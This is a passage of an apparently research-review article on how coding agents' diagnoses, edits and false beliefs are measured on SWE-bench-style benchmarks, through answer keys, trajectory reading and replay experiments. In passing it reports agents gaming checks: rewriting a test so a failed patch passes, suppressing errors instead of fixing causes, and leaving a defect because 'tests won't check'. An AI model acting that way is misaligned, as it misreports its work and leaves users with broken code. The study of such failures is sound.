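Kim and colleagues examined 350 tasks that at least two models had solved. In 93.7% of them, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions, and in the rest they had at least one function in common. Xinyu Shi and colleagues compared successful patches from the same model's runs with and without lists of suspicious locations. In 1,095 cases on SWE-bench Verified, a model solved a task at least twice. Its patches changed different lines in 39.3% of these cases and different files in 11.6%.

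Most of the gap between functions and lines arises because lines are a finer unit. Two agents might add the language to the cache key on different lines of make_key and still change the same function. The 11.6% figure for files is harder to explain. Patches that change different files should normally change different functions too, but Kim and colleagues' figure for functions is only 6.3%. Edits outside any function, such as a new constant or a release note, may explain some of this, since they change the set of files but not the set of functions.

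Task selection probably explains some of the rest. Kim and colleagues included a task only if two different models solved it, which favours easy bugs, as they acknowledge. Xinyu Shi and colleagues required only two successes by one model, so they could include bugs that the other models failed to fix. The locations recommended to the agent also differed between Shi and colleagues' runs, and some were wrong, which may have spread the patches over more files.

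Neither study can show how much correct fixes vary for tasks that no model solved. This especially weakens TRAJEVAL, because it classifies failures, but the evidence that its answer key is fair comes from successes. Agreement between models may also come from memorization, since models that have memorized the same fix will edit the same function even if a different fix would work as well.

It is less clear how often successful agents match the developers than how often they match each other. Kim and colleagues found an edit recall below 0.8 in only 8.6% of successful runs. Some of these patches covered only part of the reference patch, such as two of four functions, and others fixed the bug through entirely different code. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, by contrast, reports that about 70% of successful patches on Verified missed at least one function the developers changed. The two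 results are hard to reconcile because the average reference patch changes about two functions, so missing one will usually bring recall below 0.8.

The way each study identifies functions is the most likely of three possible causes of such a large gap. Kim and colleagues take the reference functions from the header line above each hunk in a diff. This line names the nearest function that starts above the hunk, which may be the one before the function that the developers changed. Differences between models are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Counting edits that the agent later undid would raise recall somewhat, but probably not by enough in runs that ended well. Until someone applies both methods of identifying functions to the same patches, it would be unwise to compare function-level match rates from different papers.

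Line-level answer keys are also ambiguous when a fix only inserts lines, because no line in the buggy code corresponds to it. An agent could reasonably point to the line above or below a missing check. Xinyu Shi and colleagues report that the reference patch consists entirely of inserted lines in 20.0% of the tasks in Verified and has at least one insert-only location in 52.4%. Function-level keys don't always work either, because 41 of the 500 reference patches (8.2%) change nothing inside an existing function. About half of these patches make changes at the level of a module or class, and most of the others add a new function. H should be empty for these tasks, so edit recall would have a denominator of zero.

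Broadening the answer key penalizes agents for not reading code that they didn't need. Kim and colleagues tried adding the direct callers and callees of each reference function, along with the files that contain them. The key grew from about one file per task to about 12, and average search recall fell from 0.756 to 0.292. As a result, 4,379 runs that had been in later categories became Search failures, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. They also tried adding every function in the reference files, which contain 102 functions on average, and 94.5% of trajectories ended up as Read failures.

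Kim and colleagues also suggest collecting several valid patches per task and measuring recall against all their locations combined. This could repeat the problem on a smaller scale. If one valid patch changes make_key and another gives French pages their own addresses, an agent that makes either repair will cover only some of those locations. Scoring the agent against each valid patch separately and keeping the best score would avoid this.

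### An answer key from what successful agents read

*SWE-Explore* (2026) tests how well an agent finds relevant code, without asking it to write a patch. The agent receives an issue and a repository, and returns a ranked list of relevant code regions within a fixed line limit. The benchmark scores this list against an answer key taken from successful runs. It has 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten programming languages.

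The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes how the researchers built the key. For each issue, they had at least two successful runs by strong models, from which they extracted the files and lines the agents had read before fixing the bug. They treated overlap between runs as a sign of useful context, then filled in missing passages and reviewed every region by hand. The key depends on the reading habits of the agents that succeeded rather than on where one developer chose to make the fix, and a passage may appear in several runs because most agents look there first.

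General coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, usually found the right files but covered only 14% to 19% of the core lines. Their scores were nearly identical, and stronger models didn't close the gap between finding files and finding lines. CoSIL, which searches a graph of connections in the code, covered many more of the lines. But when Xinyu Shi and colleagues gave CoSIL's lists to agents, the agents produced almost no additional repairs, so better coverage in a search test doesn't guarantee better patches. TRAJEVAL reports a higher average read recall of 0.58 to 0.71 on SWE-bench Verified, but the results don't conflict, because TRAJEVAL counts functions that the developers changed and *SWE-Explore* counts lines that successful agents consulted.

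The researchers also tested how much of this code a repair needs. They gave a model 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the core regions, sometimes with irrelevant code added. On the easier tasks, most repairs failed when less than half of the core was visible, and the success rate jumped when the visible share rose from 50% to 75%. Irrelevant code did little harm once the core regions were included. On harder tasks, more context helped much less. The Decoder concludes that agents should read more and filter less. The result also suggests that TRAJEVAL's cutoff of 0.5 may be lenient, since an agent that has seen exactly half of the relevant code may not have seen enough to understand the bug.

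A consistency check needs a list of the locations the agent blames. A ranked list of regions is similar, and the agent commits to it before any patch exists, but it can include relevant code that isn't at fault. For the cache bug, a good list would include the home view and render as well as make_key, because an agent has to read them to see how the wrong page reaches the visitor. If the agent then repaired only the key and the order of the calls, its patch would exactly match a correct diagnosis but leave much of its list unedited.

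## Reading trajectories to find where diagnosis and edit part

Comparing locations uses only the place the agent blamed and the code it changed. The trajectory records the steps in between, so a reader can look for the one where the agent stopped working on the cause it had named.

### Thoughts, actions and results

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, split each trajectory into steps, each with a thought (a piece of the agent's written reasoning), an action and its result. They labelled how neighbouring parts relate. An action is aligned with the preceding thought if it carries out what the agent proposed there, and misaligned otherwise. Misalignment can mislead the agent. For example, if the agent proposes running the tests related to the bug but runs unrelated ones, it may see them pass and conclude that the bug is fixed.

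The sample had 120 trajectories with 2,822 model interactions, 40 trajectories from each of three agents. RepairAgent worked on Java bugs from Defects4J, while AutoCodeRover and OpenHands worked on SWE-bench Lite. Misalignment was rare but more common in failed runs:

| Agent | Misaligned steps, successful runs | Misaligned steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
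| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 4.8% |

These differences come from small samples. Only about ten runs per agent succeeded. AutoCodeRover takes six steps on average, so its successful runs contain roughly 60 thought–action pairs. Even at the failed runs' misalignment rate of 4.8%, only about three of those pairs would be misaligned.

Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a misalignment, compared with one of its ten successful runs, but run length could account for much of this gap. Failed runs averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22, so failed runs had more chances to contain a misalignment. If every step had a 1.4% chance of misalignment, 43% of 40-step runs and 27% of 22-step runs would contain at least one. The agents are also old (RepairAgent used GPT-3.5), so the rates may not hold for current models.

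A bigger problem for measuring consistency is that every step can be aligned in a run whose patch doesn't match its diagnosis. Suppose the agent in the invented cache bug arrived at Patch 2 like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The key leaves out the language, so add it. | Edit make_key (hunk A) | The edit succeeds. |
| 2 | The reported test should pass now. | Run the test | It fails. The French home page is still in English. |
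| 3 | The home page should not come from the cache. | Add the no-cache flag and the check for it (hunks B and D) | The edits succeed. |
| 4 | The reported test should pass now. | Run the test | It passes. |

Each action matches the thought beside it, but the agent stops following its diagnosis at step 3, when it turns to the home page without finding out why hunk A had no effect or naming another cause. To notice this, a reader has to remember the diagnosis from step 1 and compare every later edit with it, replacing it whenever the agent states a new one.

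Bouzenia and Pradel labelled relations only within a step or between consecutive steps, because they found longer-range relations hard to label systematically. They would probably label step 3 a divergence, meaning a thought that turns in a new direction. But an agent that stops reading code and starts reproducing the bug gets the same label, and that is often a good move. 37 of RepairAgent's 40 runs contained a divergence, so the label alone can't identify the runs that abandoned a diagnosis.

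### Marking the decisive step by hand

In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had annotators look for the step where a run went wrong. They sampled 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three tools had failed. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two were agents, and the third, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of stages.

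Two people read each case independently. They chose one or more types of failure, marked the step where the decisive failure emerged, and wrote down its cause and effects. Kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.72 to 0.77, both for the type of failure and for the step in the two agents' runs. The agreement on the step is good for such a fine judgment, because ordinary kappa treats a difference of one step as complete disagreement.

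In several of the failure types, the agent departs from its own diagnosis. In what Liu and colleagues call context amnesia, the agent loses track of its goal or its edits. On one Django task, an agent correctly identified a grouping error in a database query, ran into an unrelated setup problem, and then pursued the wrong issue. In a validation retreat, the agent changes the test instead of the faulty code. After its patch failed on another Django task, the agent rewrote its test script, arguing that the new version was closer to how people use Django.

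Other types are harder to classify. An evasive repair suppresses a symptom, for example by catching an error and ignoring it. One agent did this when two database optimizations in Django conflicted. Its patch was inconsistent with its diagnosis if it had named the conflict as the cause, but the patch may have matched a shallow diagnosis that blamed only the line that raised the error.

The same question arises when an agent follows a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) and handles the error where the crash occurred instead of in the code that caused it. The failure types don't indicate what the agent said the cause was, so adding up their frequencies doesn't give a rate of mismatch.

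### Kim and colleagues' automatic classes

The main round of annotation by Liu and colleagues took 620 person-hours, or about four hours per task. At that pace, the 914 failures that Kim and colleagues examined would have taken nearly 3,800 hours. These were SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that TRAJEVAL had labelled Edit-Quality (right place, wrong patch). Kim and colleagues sorted them with three automatic signals:

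- deletion overlap, the share of the lines deleted in the reference patch that also appear in the agent's edits during the run
- token overlap, the share of the tokens added in the reference patch that the agent's edits reproduced
- edit count, the number of times the agent edited a file that the reference patch changes

A rule checks these signals in a fixed order and assigns each run to the first class that fits. If the edit count is zero, the run is an Execution Gap. If both overlaps are above 0.5, the agent wrote something close to the reference patch, and the rule calls the run Near-Correct Corrupted. Runs with moderate deletion overlap go to various kinds of wrong or incomplete fix. Most of the remaining runs with at least three edits count as Confused Thrashing, and the form of the code decides the rest. Kim and colleagues group the results into five broader classes:

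| Class | Share of the 914 failures | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence Collapse | 39.7% | The agent reached the right code, then lost or overwrote its progress. |
| Semantic Error | 33.0% | It wrote the wrong logic in the right place. |
| Intra-File Mislocalization | 17.6% | It edited the wrong function in the right file. |
| Scope/Completeness | 7.9% | It fixed only part of the problem. |
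| Execution Gap | 1.8% | It seemed to understand the problem but made no edit to the right file. |

Coherence Collapse combines Confused Thrashing (29.1%) with Near-Correct Corrupted (10.6%). Kim and colleagues warn that only token overlap with the reference patch separates Coherence Collapse from Semantic Error. In both, the agent reaches the right place and writes incorrect code, so the two classes may have the same causes. When they varied the thresholds, the share of Coherence Collapse ranged from 36% to 56%.

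To check the rule, a second author labelled 100 of the failures without seeing its output. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.80 with three broad classes, 0.71 with five and 0.68 with six. With the three broad classes, the labels differed on ten failures, all of which the second author had labelled Coherence Collapse.

The signals don't fully support some of the interpretations. Kim and colleagues define Confused Thrashing as three or more edits that all disappear from the final patch, but their printed rule checks the number of edits and the overlap, not whether the edits survive. Deletion overlap has no natural value when the reference patch only inserts lines, which is common in Verified. The label Intra-File Mislocalization is odd because the runs it describes were selected for editing at least half of the right functions.

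The evidence is strongest for the 97 Near-Correct Corrupted runs, because Kim and colleagues compared the agents' intermediate edits with the reference patch hunk by hunk. Five edits matched it exactly (ignoring details such as spacing and comments), 25 were close, 66 matched partly and one was different. All five exact matches passed the full set of tests when the researchers submitted them, so these agents had solved the task and later broke their solution.

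In one of the five, Qwen3-32B had correctly made a Django text field skip its length check when the field had no maximum length. Fourteen steps later, it attempted the same fix and accidentally deleted another line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the error, although the intended repair had not changed. A reader who saw only that patch might have thought the agent never knew how to fix the bug.

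Most cases of Coherence Collapse are less clear. On a Django bug in date parsing, GPT-5 edited the right code twice, tried two more edits that failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer there, and then changed an unrelated file. If it had named a new cause in that file, the patch could be consistent with its last diagnosis. None of the three signals uses the agent's thoughts, so the 39.7% includes agents that switched to a new diagnosis as well as agents whose edits stopped matching their diagnosis.

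The same is true of Execution Gap, even though the class is supposed to contain agents that understood the problem. On the multilingual PolyBench Verified, it made up 8.6% of Edit-Quality failures. Kim and colleagues read ten of these runs by hand. In four, the agent looked at the right file several times but submitted an empty or unrelated patch. In the other six, it read the file closely and decided the fix belonged in a neighbouring module. Those six agents appear to have acted on a wrong diagnosis, which is consistent behaviour, so the class can't be used to count agents that failed to act on what they knew.

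### What the agent accepts as a fix

An edit that departs from the diagnosis can also go unnoticed because the agent's own check is too weak. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) follows five agents on SWE-bench Verified from the issue description to the final check of the patch. A language model summarized each step, people corrected the summaries, and the researchers merged similar steps into a map of how the agents work. The map's three main parts are locating the bug, writing the patch and reproducing the bug with a test.

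The reproduction test turns the agent's idea of the failure into code it can run. For two of the agents, Ceka and colleagues counted patches that passed the agent's own test but failed the benchmark's tests. This happened in 17% to 26% of the tasks for which SWE-agent produced a patch, depending on the model, and in 4% to 5% for Agentless. Agentless's rate is lower partly because fewer of its patches passed its own tests. Only 41% to 57% of the reproduction tests triggered the bug.

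When a patch passes only the agent's own test, the agent may have followed a diagnosis that was too narrow or departed from a good one, as in Patch 2. A reader has to trace the test back to the diagnosis to tell which happened.

Most of this work looks at failed runs, so it misses symptom fixes that pass the tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores 1,136 passing OpenHands runs on 47 tasks from Verified. Its program labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then compares the run with a map that combines other passing runs on the same task, and gives a higher score to runs that cover similar steps in a sensible order. Sahoo and colleagues call the low-scoring runs Lucky Passes. They found 122 (10.7%), with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

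Many Lucky Passes have little to do with a mismatch between diagnosis and edit. In 42 of them the agent found a working patch through repeated trial and error, and in 15 it took an unusual but valid approach. Sahoo and colleagues describe 41 runs, or 3.6% of all passing runs, as partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps. These are the most relevant group and would be good candidates for a closer reading.

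That figure doesn't estimate how many passing patches are symptom fixes, because the program sorted the runs by signals such as how much of the map they covered, and a short, correct repair could end up in this group. A symptom fix could also score well if it was common among the passing runs. If most passing runs on the cache bug had turned off caching for the home page, that would count as the normal solution in the map, and a run that repaired the key might look unusual.

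The seven raters in *AgentLens*, two of them language models, agreed almost perfectly on the step labels, with a kappa of 0.93. Recognizing that an agent is running a test is much easier than judging whether its edit addresses the cause it named.

### Whether the departure caused the failure

Reading a trajectory can show that an agent stopped following its diagnosis, and often at which step, but usually not that this caused the run to fail. Hard bugs tend to produce longer runs, more confusion and more failures, so these departures would be more common in failed runs even if they did no harm.

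Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that their study shows associations, not causes, but they also write that a single misalignment can cause a failure. Their main example is a RepairAgent run on the bug Compress_13. The agent had found a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but at step 5 it submitted an empty fix. A correct patch was available at step 6, yet the run continued to step 38. Bouzenia and Pradel blame the empty fix for the delay. But in the same two steps, the agent wrote first that all the tests had passed and then that the bug was still there. It may have kept going because it misread the test results, and the record doesn't show which error mattered more.

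The order of events can also mislead. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that a real error in a trajectory may come after the one that decided the outcome. For example, an agent may misunderstand a bug at step 5 and abandon its stated diagnosis at step 20, but sticking to that diagnosis would not have helped. In *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026) caution that a trajectory alone can't show whether a correction would work.

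The five exact matches that Kim and colleagues found are an exception. In each, the intermediate patch passed the tests and the final one failed, so the later edits must have caused the failure. But this evidence comes from running the tests rather than reading the trajectory.

Liu and colleagues added a second agent to review the first one's plans and progress. The pair solved 24 of 108 tasks that OpenHands had failed, including five that had involved evasive repair. This suggests that better oversight can prevent some symptom fixes, but a fresh attempt without a reviewer might also have solved some of the tasks. A single agent with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved seven. The reviewer could also influence many steps in a run, so the result doesn't show which correction led to a solution. Showing that would require changing one step and rerunning the agent from there.

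### Hindsight

Annotators who know how a run ended may read it differently. If they know that it failed, they will look for a cause, and a change of direction is an obvious candidate, though the same change might look like good judgment in a successful run.

The studies of failures are all exposed to this bias to some degree. Liu and colleagues' pilot annotators used test outcomes as well as trajectories to develop the failure types, and every case in the main sample included a failure. Kim and colleagues' second rater worked only on failed runs and had the reference patch. Someone who knows the right answer will easily recognize an early edit that comes close, and may then see every later edit as a loss of progress. This could be why the second rater found more Coherence Collapse than the rule detected.

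Automatic scores can also incorporate hindsight. Sahoo and colleagues tuned a version of their score to separate passing runs from failing ones, and used its cutoff to define a Lucky Pass. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a passing run that resembles a failing one, and it doesn't necessarily have a bad diagnosis or an inconsistent patch.

A study of consistency can avoid most of this bias because annotators don't need the benchmark's test results or the reference patch. They could read a mix of passing and failing runs with the benchmark's verdict hidden, and mark the first edit that departs from the agent's current diagnosis. They could still partly infer the outcome from the agent's own test runs.

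## Correcting a false claim and replaying the run

To find out whether a false statement led to a defect, a researcher can stop the agent just before it submits its patch, correct the statement, and see whether the patch changes. Wang and colleagues did this for 182 false statements, which they picked out after checking more than 76,000 statements against the code.

### Extracting and checking the claims

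Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B in the agent framework mini-swe-agent. They chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro on which all four models finished normally and submitted a patch. Of the 400 patches, 212 passed all the required tests and 188 failed.

GPT-5.6 Luna then read the chain of thought one step at a time and extracted 76,537 claims about the task. It did not see the reference patch or the test results, because they might have led it to pick out claims in hindsight. Each claim had to be checkable without looking at the agent's own edits. This excluded plans ("I'll add the language to the key") and descriptions of the patch ("the key now includes the language"), although such statements would often show a mismatch with the code most clearly.

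There are four types of claim. The invented examples in the table show what the agent in the cache bug might have written before it made hunk A.

| Type of claim | Invented example | Share of all claims | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | The site works out the visitor's language before it calls make_key. | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| Gap | make_key leaves out the language. | 2.3% | at least 10.2% |
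| Requirement | French visitors must get French pages. | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| Fix mechanism | Adding request.language to the key will keep the two versions apart. | 22.0% | 14.7% |

The first and last examples are false, because the site works out the language only after it has called make_key.

A checking agent, also built on GPT-5.6 Luna, judged every claim. It worked in a fresh copy of the original repository, where it could run code and look up library documentation. It had to cite evidence whenever it called a claim true or false. It saw neither the patch nor the test results, so it couldn't call a claim false just because the run had failed. It supported 81.8% of the claims, refuted 11.2% and left the rest undecided. Two of the researchers reviewed 896 of the refuted claims and agreed with the checker on 773, a precision of 86.3%. Adjusting the 11.2% for this precision gives the estimate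 of 9.6%. This is a minimum, because nobody looked for false claims that the checker had missed.

*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter form of claim-level checking, in which a language model translates an agent's claims about code into formal logic for verification. This requires a formal statement of what would make the answer correct, which is fairly easy to write for memory errors but probably much harder for a requirement like "French visitors must get French pages". Wang and colleagues' checker can check any claim written in ordinary prose, but some of its verdicts are wrong.

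Of the false claims the researchers confirmed, 53.3% named the right object but misstated what it does or must do, and only 11.3% referred to a wrong or nonexistent object. Checking whether a named object such as make_key exists would therefore catch few of these errors.

### Tracing defects to claims

False claims are so common that you can infer little about the patch from finding one. They occurred in 205 of the 212 resolved runs (96.7%), and the two runs with the most (128 each) both resolved their tasks. Failed runs contained more false claims on average (25.2 against 17.9), but mainly because they contained more claims of every kind. Many false claims did no harm because the agent corrected itself. For example, Qwen3.8 wrongly assumed that a library treated versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, and dropped the assumption when its own check failed. In other runs, the patch didn't depend on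 the false claim.

To find the harmful claims, two of the researchers divided the 188 failed runs between them. To identify the defects in each run's patch, they wrote an edit that made the patch pass the tests and meet the task's requirements. They then read the run's whole chain of thought for false claims linked to a defect. A claim was linked if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid the defect. They found 182 linked claims in 127 of the 188 runs (67.6%).

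One linked claim comes from a task on the forum software NodeBB, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. Its reasoning in step 28 includes the question of whether upper and lower case mattered, followed by the answer "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing LOCKED.

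The checker had flagged 4,741 claims in the failed runs, about 26 for every linked claim. A reviewer given the full list would have to read through many harmless errors to find the claim that mattered. That claim might not even be on the list, since the checker had refuted only 150 of the 182 linked claims.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) also identifies false beliefs as a leading cause of failure. It sorts the decisive errors of command-line coding agents by what triggered them, and false premises triggered 30.7%, more than anything else. That figure depends on a classification of errors, whereas Wang and colleagues also tested their links by experiment.

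### Results of the replays

Wang and colleagues replayed each of these runs until just before submission, then sent the agent a user message that corrected one linked claim. The agent could then revise its patch and submit it. The researcher who had traced the claim judged whether the new patch fixed the linked defect.

In a task from Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash claimed that whenever a check for a firewall rule failed, the program also had to check that the rule's chain (a named list of rules) existed. Only user-defined chains need this second check. After receiving this correction in a message, the agent changed the code to skip the second check for built-in chains, and the new patch resolved the task.

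For each run, the researchers also did one replay in which a single message corrected all the linked claims. They scored these replays only by the tests.

| Outcome | One claim corrected (182 replays) | All linked claims corrected (127 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked defect fixed | 162 (89.0%) | not judged |
| More tests passed | 34 (18.7%) | 37 (29.1%) |
| Task resolved | 21 (11.5%) | 22 (17.3%) |

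Far fewer replays passed more tests than fixed the linked defect, because other defects remained or the tests didn't exercise the repaired behaviour.

The revisions were small. The new patch differed from the old one by a median of 13 lines, while the original patches changed a median of 101. This partly answers an objection in *Repair or Resample* (2026), that a successful rerun may have avoided the recorded failure by chance instead of repairing it. An agent that had effectively started over would probably have produced a very different patch. Wang and colleagues resumed the run just before submission because resuming at the step with the false claim might have produced a final patch too different from the original to compare.

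The two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, fixed the linked defect in all 74 of their replays. The two older models failed to fix it in 20 of 108. In about half of those 20, the agent didn't change the defective code, and DeepSeek-V3.2 resubmitted its original patch unchanged three times. In the others, the agent tried to act on the correction but got it wrong. The message to Qwen3.6, for instance, included the fact that a class has a dict() method but no to_dict() method. The agent replaced the call to to_dict() with dict(obj), which is also wrong. These 20 replays are directly relevant to consistency because each agent had just been given the correct fact and still didn't apply it in its patch. They can't show how often agents fail to act on conclusions they reached themselves.

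### False beliefs and consistency

In most of the traced defects, the agent seems to have acted faithfully on a false claim. The Flipt patch, whose validation method never ran, is typical. A consistency check would pass it, because the code does what the reasoning called for. Catching such failures also requires checking whether the reasoning is true.

The false belief was rarely the diagnosis. Of the 182 linked claims, 69 concerned existing code, 61 the requirements and 50 the fix mechanism. Only two were gap claims, which are claims about what is wrong with the code. Agents may be right about the fault more often than about the facts around it, but they also make few gap claims.

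This scarcity is a problem for a consistency checker, which has to find about four claims among some 190 before it can compare them with the patch. Wang and colleagues' extraction may not be reliable enough for this. When two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 2,149 extracted claims, 3.8% had the wrong type. That error rate is higher than the share of gap claims, so a list of gap claims could include many that don't belong or miss many that do.

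A false belief can also be hard to distinguish from a mismatch. Suppose the agent in the cache bug wrote all four claims in the table of examples and then made hunk A. Its diagnosis is true, but the key still lacks the language, so the patch is inconsistent with the diagnosis. Yet the agent was trying to carry out its diagnosis and failed because it was wrong about the order of the calls. Wang and colleagues' method would trace the defect to that false claim, while a consistency check would flag the same defect as a mismatch. Some of the 50 linked claims about fix mechanisms may be of this kind, since in each one the agent says an edit will achieve something it doesn't.

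### The 61 failures without a linked claim

In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim linked to a defect. The patch did not necessarily depart from correct reasoning in all of these runs, but it did in the Open Library task. There, DeepSeek-V3.2 listed solr_update among the functions to move into a new module but never added it. Two test files then crashed on import. Comparing the agent's list with the new module would have exposed the omission without running any code.

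Other failures in this group have little to do with the reasoning. In a Navidrome task, Qwen3.6 wrote the diff for a new file by hand. The header declared 77 lines but the hunk contained 81, so the submitted file was cut short and the project didn't build, although the same file had compiled in the agent's environment. An agent can also make a faulty edit without mentioning it in its reasoning, so a checker has no statement to compare with the edit. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing each hunk back to the agent's reasoning, which would at least flag such edits. They don't break the 61 down by kind.

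Some of the 61 patches may not be wrong. The runs came from SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, including 141 mainly because the tests required something the instructions never stated. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, two agent setups followed the instructions and reported an application's name as Sample.app, but the test expected Sample. An agent can fail a task like this without believing anything false, which would put the run among the 61. But a researcher who knew what the test expected might decide that the agent had misread the requirement and count the run among the 127 instead.

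Human error may also have contributed to the 61. The two researchers divided the runs between them, so a linked claim that one overlooked was unlikely to be found later.

Mismatches can also occur among the other 339 runs. In the 127 runs with linked claims, the edits needed to fix the linked defects made up only 40.1% of the lines in the researchers' corrections on average, which means much of what was wrong with those patches had some other source. The researchers didn't trace the 212 passing patches. In one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a method to JavaScript arrays in a way that makes the method's name appear when a program loops over an array, and left this in because "tests won't check". The actual number of mismatches could therefore be higher or lower than 61.

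### Whether the claim caused the defect

Wang and colleagues conclude that the linked claims caused the defects, because the patches changed where and how the corrections indicated. The replays show that the correct information was usually enough to repair the defect, but not that the false belief had produced it. An agent that receives a correction also learns that something is wrong with its patch, and roughly where to look. If the agent in the cache bug were told that the site works out the language after it calls make_key, it would probably look at the order of the calls whether or not it had ever believed the opposite.

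Agents also tend to follow what users tell them, even when it is wrong. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added misleading suggestions to benchmark tasks, pointing to a wrong file, a wrong change or a wrong root cause. On SWE-bench Pro, four of the five models solved fewer tasks with these suggestions. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 53.8% to 37.2%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gained slightly. If an agent often acts on false messages, acting on a true one is weak evidence about what it believed before.

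The replays also lack a control to show how often an agent repairs its patch when it gets a second chance but no correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes one. A model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes a different action for it. The researchers restore the exact state before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, repeat the procedure with the agent's original action, and subtract the success rate for the original action from the rate for the new one. When they replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, although they had selected failures that the agent rarely recovered from in an earlier replay test. These were office tasks such as refunds and product recalls, and most of the replays resumed well before the end, so the rate for a coding agent about to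 submit could be very different.

The nearest thing to a placebo for code is an exploratory test in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5 took a second look at patches for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with general advice on inspecting assumptions and execution paths but no information about the particular bug. It fixed eight of 93 failing patches (8.6%) and broke two that had passed. Correcting all the linked claims resolved 17.3% of the runs that had linked claims. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, but it suggests that a second look could account for some of the newly resolved tasks. A second look seems less likely to explain the 89.0%, because an agent without a hint would have to find the one linked defect by itself nearly every time.

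A fairer test would compare three messages sent at the same point in the run. One would ask the agent to check its patch again, another would name the relevant code without saying what was wrong, and the last would give the full correction. If the agent repaired many more defects after the full correction than after the location alone, the improvement would have to come from the content of the claim. This result would still only show what helps the agent repair a finished patch.

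To learn whether the false claim produced the defect in the first place, researchers would have to change the claim itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should restore the state at that point, alter only that part of the history and let the agent continue. In Wang and colleagues' replays, the false claim stayed in the agent's history and a later message contradicted it. Researchers would have to rewrite the claim at the step where it first appears, because a rewrite just before submission would leave in place the code the agent had built on it. The patches would then vary more, as Wang and colleagues feared, so researchers would have to run each version several times and count how often the defect came back.

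Restoring the state can also be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration with tools that failed at random. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in nine of 24 cases at a low failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a higher one, because the saved state omitted the random number generator's position. Canale and Soulis guard against such differences by rerunning every recorded action and checking that its output is identical before they intervene.

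The 89.0% also depends on the judgment of the person who traced the claim and wrote the expected fix. That person may have been inclined to see the fix in the new patch. A second judge who didn't know which patches came from a correction would make the figure more reliable.

It is uncertain how far these rates apply to the best current models. Wang and colleagues used one framework and four open-weight models, which resolved between 43% and 64% of the tasks. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks in the cleaned-up version of the benchmark, and its few remaining failures may have quite different causes. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because the claims would have to come from the raw chain of thought, which Anthropic doesn't release.

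## Giving the agent the right location or cause

An oracle experiment gives the agent correct information at the start of a run, whereas Wang and colleagues corrected agents at the end, when a patch already existed. Researchers usually take the location or cause of each bug from the reference patch, add it to the bug report, and count how many more bugs the agent repairs. If the agent still fails when given the correct location, a missing location can't be the cause of the failure.

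For the cache bug, the location hint would be make_key, and the cause hint would be that French and English pages share a key because the key leaves out the language. An agent that received both hints and still submitted Patch 1 would have failed at the repair, not the diagnosis.

### Why comparing located and unlocated bugs misleads

It would be cheaper to skip the experiment and compare the bugs that the agent, or a localization tool, located with the bugs it didn't. Let ℓ be the share of bugs located, a the pass rate on those bugs and b the pass rate on the rest. Then

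pass@1 = ℓ·a + (1 − ℓ)·b

The two groups of bugs are not equally hard to repair once located, so *a* can't be taken as the pass@1 that perfect localization would achieve.

Experiments by Xinyu Shi and colleagues show how large the error can be. GPT-5.6 Luna received lists of suspicious locations from the localization method AutoFL for 852 Java bugs. AutoFL ranked a correct location first for 538 of them, so ℓ is 63.1%. The agent repaired 79.2% of those 538 bugs and 62.7% of the others, which gives a pass@1 of 73.1%. Perfect localization would therefore seem to raise pass@1 by about six points, to 79.2%.

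But without any list, the agent repaired the same share of the 538 bugs, 79.2%, and 64.6% of the others, so most of the gap between the two groups existed without the list. Bugs that are easy to locate also tend to be easy to repair, perhaps because their reports are clearer or their fixes smaller. In all 18 of the study's comparisons, unaided agents did better on bugs where the method's first location was correct than on bugs where its whole list was wrong.

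An oracle experiment avoids this problem by giving the agent the location of every bug, including the hard ones, and comparing the results with unaided runs on the same bugs.

### Results with correct locations and causes

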